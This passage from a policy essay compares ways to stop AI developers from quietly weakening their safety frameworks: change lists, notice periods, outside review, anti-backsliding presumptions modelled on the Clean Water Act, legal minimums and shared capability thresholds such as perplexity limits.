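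Any of these rules would have to cover voluntary frameworks, because a rule that covered only statutory ones would not have applied to Anthropic's pause.

### A list of every change

Zhu proposes an "enumeration duty", under which a developer would list each material change to a commitment and its direction, such as stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. xAI's list for June 2026 would have had 44 entries, 24 of them marked as weaker, and one entry would have recorded the end of its limit on dishonesty. DeepMind would have had to list what changed in its threshold for automated research, rather than say only that it had "sharpened" it. For the eight revisions that developers published with a description of the changes, they would also have had to list the 252 changes that readers could not identify from those descriptions.

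This would take very little work. A list of the 86 material changes in Anthropic's version 3.0, at 30 words an entry, would run to about 2,600 words, less than a fifth of what Anthropic published about the revision anyway.

The developer would state whether each change strengthens or weakens its framework, and outsiders would check that. The AI Office could start checking now, since it already receives every signatory's updates. The hard cases are changes that strengthen a commitment in one respect and weaken it in another. A developer should have to report both effects.

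Zhu thinks a redline would satisfy the duty "mechanically", but he requires developers to state the direction of a change, which a redline does not always show. He also warns that a developer could mark every edit and leave the important ones unflagged. Requiring a list as well as a redline would deal with this, since readers could use the redline to find anything missing from the list.

A list would not have prevented any of these changes, but it would help, mainly by informing critics and auditors. As Zhu points out, an auditor who works only from the current text accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline.

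### Notice and outside review

SB 53 gives a developer 30 days after a change to publish its reasons. A legislature could instead require 30 days' notice before a developer weakens a commitment, while letting it strengthen commitments at once. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Under a 30-day notice rule, it would have had to postpone the release or meet the older standard for the first 22 days afterward. Employees and regulators could also have objected before the change took effect.

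A notice requirement is easy to enforce because anyone can compare two dates. But the developer would still decide which changes count as weakenings, and it could call a weakening a clarification. The requirement would not have covered OpenAI's reading of its framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex case unless the law treated a new interpretation as a change. The main drawback is that genuine corrections would also have to wait. A month's delay seems tolerable for most of them, with an exception for emergencies, such as a filter that is found to block doctors during an epidemic.

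Independent review would go further, because a reviewer with access to confidential evidence would judge whether the reasons were true and sufficient, and publish the answer. The reviewer could have tested Anthropic's claim that it could not secure its models against state-backed thieves without something close to a pause, and asked why the company dropped cyberattacks from its framework. Anthropic could still have gone ahead with the changes whatever the reviewer concluded.

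The difficulty is finding reviewers, since Karnofsky says that no established organisations do this work. Williams and Freund reply that a company's promise to use such organisations would help create them by credibly signalling demand. Amodei writes that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary September agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Evaluators who already work inside a company could examine a proposed revision at little extra cost, but the company could ask them to leave unless the law required their presence.

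### Two models for a presumption

A factory that discharges waste into an American river needs a permit limiting how much of each pollutant it may release. Under section 402(o) of the Clean Water Act, known as the anti-backsliding rule, a regulator generally may not renew or modify the permit with limits less stringent than the comparable old ones. The main exceptions are these:

- the factory has changed materially since the regulator issued the permit;
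- new information has appeared that would have justified a weaker limit originally (revised regulations, guidance and test methods do not count);
- the regulator made a technical or legal mistake;
- events outside the factory's control make a weaker limit necessary, and there is no reasonably available remedy;
- the factory installed the required equipment and ran it properly, but still could not meet the limit.

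Even when an exception applies, the new limit may not be weaker than the national standards in force at the time or cause the river to breach its water quality standard.

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights uses a general standard instead of a list. Its General Comment 3, of 1990, states that any "deliberately retrogressive measures", by which a government cuts back on rights such as health care or education, need "the most careful consideration". The government must justify them in light of all the rights in the covenant and show that it is making full use of the resources it has. A later comment, on social security, adds that the committee will look at whether the government examined alternatives and involved the people affected. The committee can criticise a government but cannot overturn the measure.

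Under both models, whoever wants to weaken the rule has to justify the change. SB 53 also requires a developer to give reasons, but nobody has the job of deciding whether they are good enough.

### Anthropic and Meta under the permit test

The table applies the permit exceptions to what remained of Anthropic's commitment to pause. It does the same for Meta's requirement to stop developing models rated "critical", which Meta replaced with "Develop with Mitigations".

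| Exception | Anthropic's pause | Meta's order to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Material change to the factory | Nothing comparable | Possibly, if Meta has built much better safeguards |
| New information | Yes on ambiguous thresholds, no on competition | Possibly, if Meta has evidence that its safeguards can contain such a model |
| Mistake | Arguable for the thresholds | Meta did not claim one |
| Events outside its control | Not in February 2026 | Meta did not claim any |
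| Tried and failed | No | Meta did not claim this |

Competition clearly does not meet the terms of the exception. The escape clause in version 2.0 already provided for rivals with weaker safeguards, so the danger was not new information in 2026. Rivals' behaviour is outside Anthropic's control, but the exception applies only when a weaker limit is necessary and no other remedy is available. The situation Anthropic feared had not arisen, and if it had, Anthropic could have used the escape clause.

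The ambiguous thresholds are a harder case. Anthropic discovered the ambiguity only through experience, and the exceptions are meant for that kind of discovery. That would justify rewriting the thresholds. Whether it would also justify removing the consequence depends on whether anyone could have written a workable threshold, and a regulator would need technical expertise to judge that. Anthropic's argument that harsh consequences discourage honest reporting fits none of the exceptions.

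Meta's revision has to be judged separately for two groups of models, because it also lowered the threshold. Models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe met both the old threshold and the new one. For them, Meta weakened its framework by replacing an order to stop with permission to continue under safeguards. Models that would only "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe did not meet the old threshold, so for them even the softer consequence is an addition. The permit test compares the old and new rules for the same models, so Meta could have passed it by applying the new rule to the second group and keeping the order to stop for the first. This also answers the defence that a lower threshold required a softer consequence.

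The test does not settle whether Meta's safeguards could reduce the risk from such a model to moderate. If they could, Meta might qualify on the basis of new information. But Meta published no evidence of this with the revision, so under a presumption against weakening, the old order would stand until it did. The result is less certain for models rated "high". Meta's old text already implied that it might release one after reducing the risk, so a regulator might reasonably find no weakening.

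The UN standard would treat the two companies differently. Anthropic explained itself at length and added Risk Reports, which a reviewer looking at the policy as a whole could count in its favour. Meta gave almost no reasons and would fail for that alone. But Anthropic would have to explain why it rejected less burdensome ways of keeping more of its old promise. Williams and Freund suggest two: minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, and board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. The requirement to use all available resources would be even harder to meet, because Anthropic could perhaps have reached the higher security standard by slowing down. Under a standard this open, however, a company with good writers can make a case for almost any change.

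### Minimum content set by law

The strictest option would set minimum commitments for all developers in law. The EU Code does this in part by requiring measurable tiers for four risks. A full version would also attach consequences to the tiers. Under that version, OpenAI could not have dropped its release limits on persuasive models, and xAI would have had to publish a limit to replace the two it removed.

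Legislators or a regulator would have to choose the thresholds, and they would face the same scientific uncertainty that Anthropic could not overcome, with less access to the models. A legal minimum can also become the norm, as it did when Microsoft lengthened its review interval to match the law. Developers would have more reason to influence the law if their duties depended on it.

Anthropic circulated a draft federal AI safety bill to lawmakers that the journalist Shakeel Hashim considers much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in the House. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), he argues that the draft could make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic then said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

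The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A draft Senate bill would instead impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Neither measure depends on what a developer has promised, so a company could not escape them by editing its framework. But the draft would also override state AI laws, which could end California's requirement that developers explain changes to their frameworks.

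The Next Web reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane wants a pause mechanism in federal law. If Congress enacted one as strict as the halt requirement in OpenAI's framework, OpenAI could no longer remove that requirement by publishing a new version.

### Frozen mistakes and vague promises

A presumption against weakening could preserve the errors of 2023 and 2024, although its exceptions would allow some of them to be corrected. Larkfield, for example, could replace its faulty laboratory threshold by showing that 11 per cent of novices succeed without the model. The water rule does not count a revised test method as new information, and copying that restriction would be a mistake for AI, where the error is often in the test itself. But if every new method were accepted, a developer could loosen a threshold by changing the baseline, as Brazil did with its climate target. A reasonable compromise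 would be to accept a new test if the developer also publishes how its existing models score on both the old and new versions.

Under a presumption, frameworks could also retain promises that nobody intends to honour. Williams and Freund thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they would rather a company be honest about such limits than make commitments it won't follow. This objection is serious if the penalty is as small as California's, because a developer might leave the promise in place, break it and pay the penalty.

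The objection about vague first drafts is stronger. SB 53 already gives companies an incentive to promise less, and making a promise they could not withdraw would be riskier. The Clean Water Act mostly avoids this problem because a regulator writes the limits, whereas AI developers write their own. Applying the presumption to frameworks as they stood on some past date would prevent developers from diluting them in advance, but it would bind the companies that had promised most and barely constrain the others. Letting developers label a new commitment as a trial, with an end date, would reduce the risk of making one. Neither measure would make a company promise anything, so a presumption also needs minimum requirements for what frameworks contain.

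### Thresholds shared by all developers

None of these rules would remove the pressure from competitors, and a presumption that bound only one company might even make that company's position worse. That is the argument for limits that every developer adopts together, which OpenAI has begun to promote. In September, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (2026) called for common measurements. Two months later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure.

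Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The score is usually reported as a logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(p) over all N tokens

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions give lower scores. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that the scores of OpenAI's models have fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest. With natural logarithms, this means that the typical probability of the right token rose from 37 per cent to more than 45 per cent. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around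 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers commit not to cross a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that scores per token are not comparable between companies, because Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 1,040 for each. The model whose company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens scores 0.80, while the one whose company splits it into 1,500 scores 0.69 and appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this. A harder problem is that the abilities a model gains from reinforcement learning after its main training may not improve its predictions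 of ordinary text. Pachocki allows for "other measurements" alongside perplexity, and the limits would probably have to rely heavily on them.

OpenAI's leaders adopted the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

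That criticism is fair to the post as written but too harsh on the underlying idea. A shared limit that developers could loosen only after a milestone named in advance would be a presumption against weakening with a single exception. A rival's behaviour would not be grounds for loosening it. But if the milestone stays undefined, developers could loosen the limit together whenever it became inconvenient, and no company would look worse than the rest.

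Sam Altman and Pachocki have both said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, yet version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a competitor clause. OpenAI could show that it means this by deleting the clause, which would not require anyone else's agreement. A shared limit would require other companies to agree, and a Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that all of them would: "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?"
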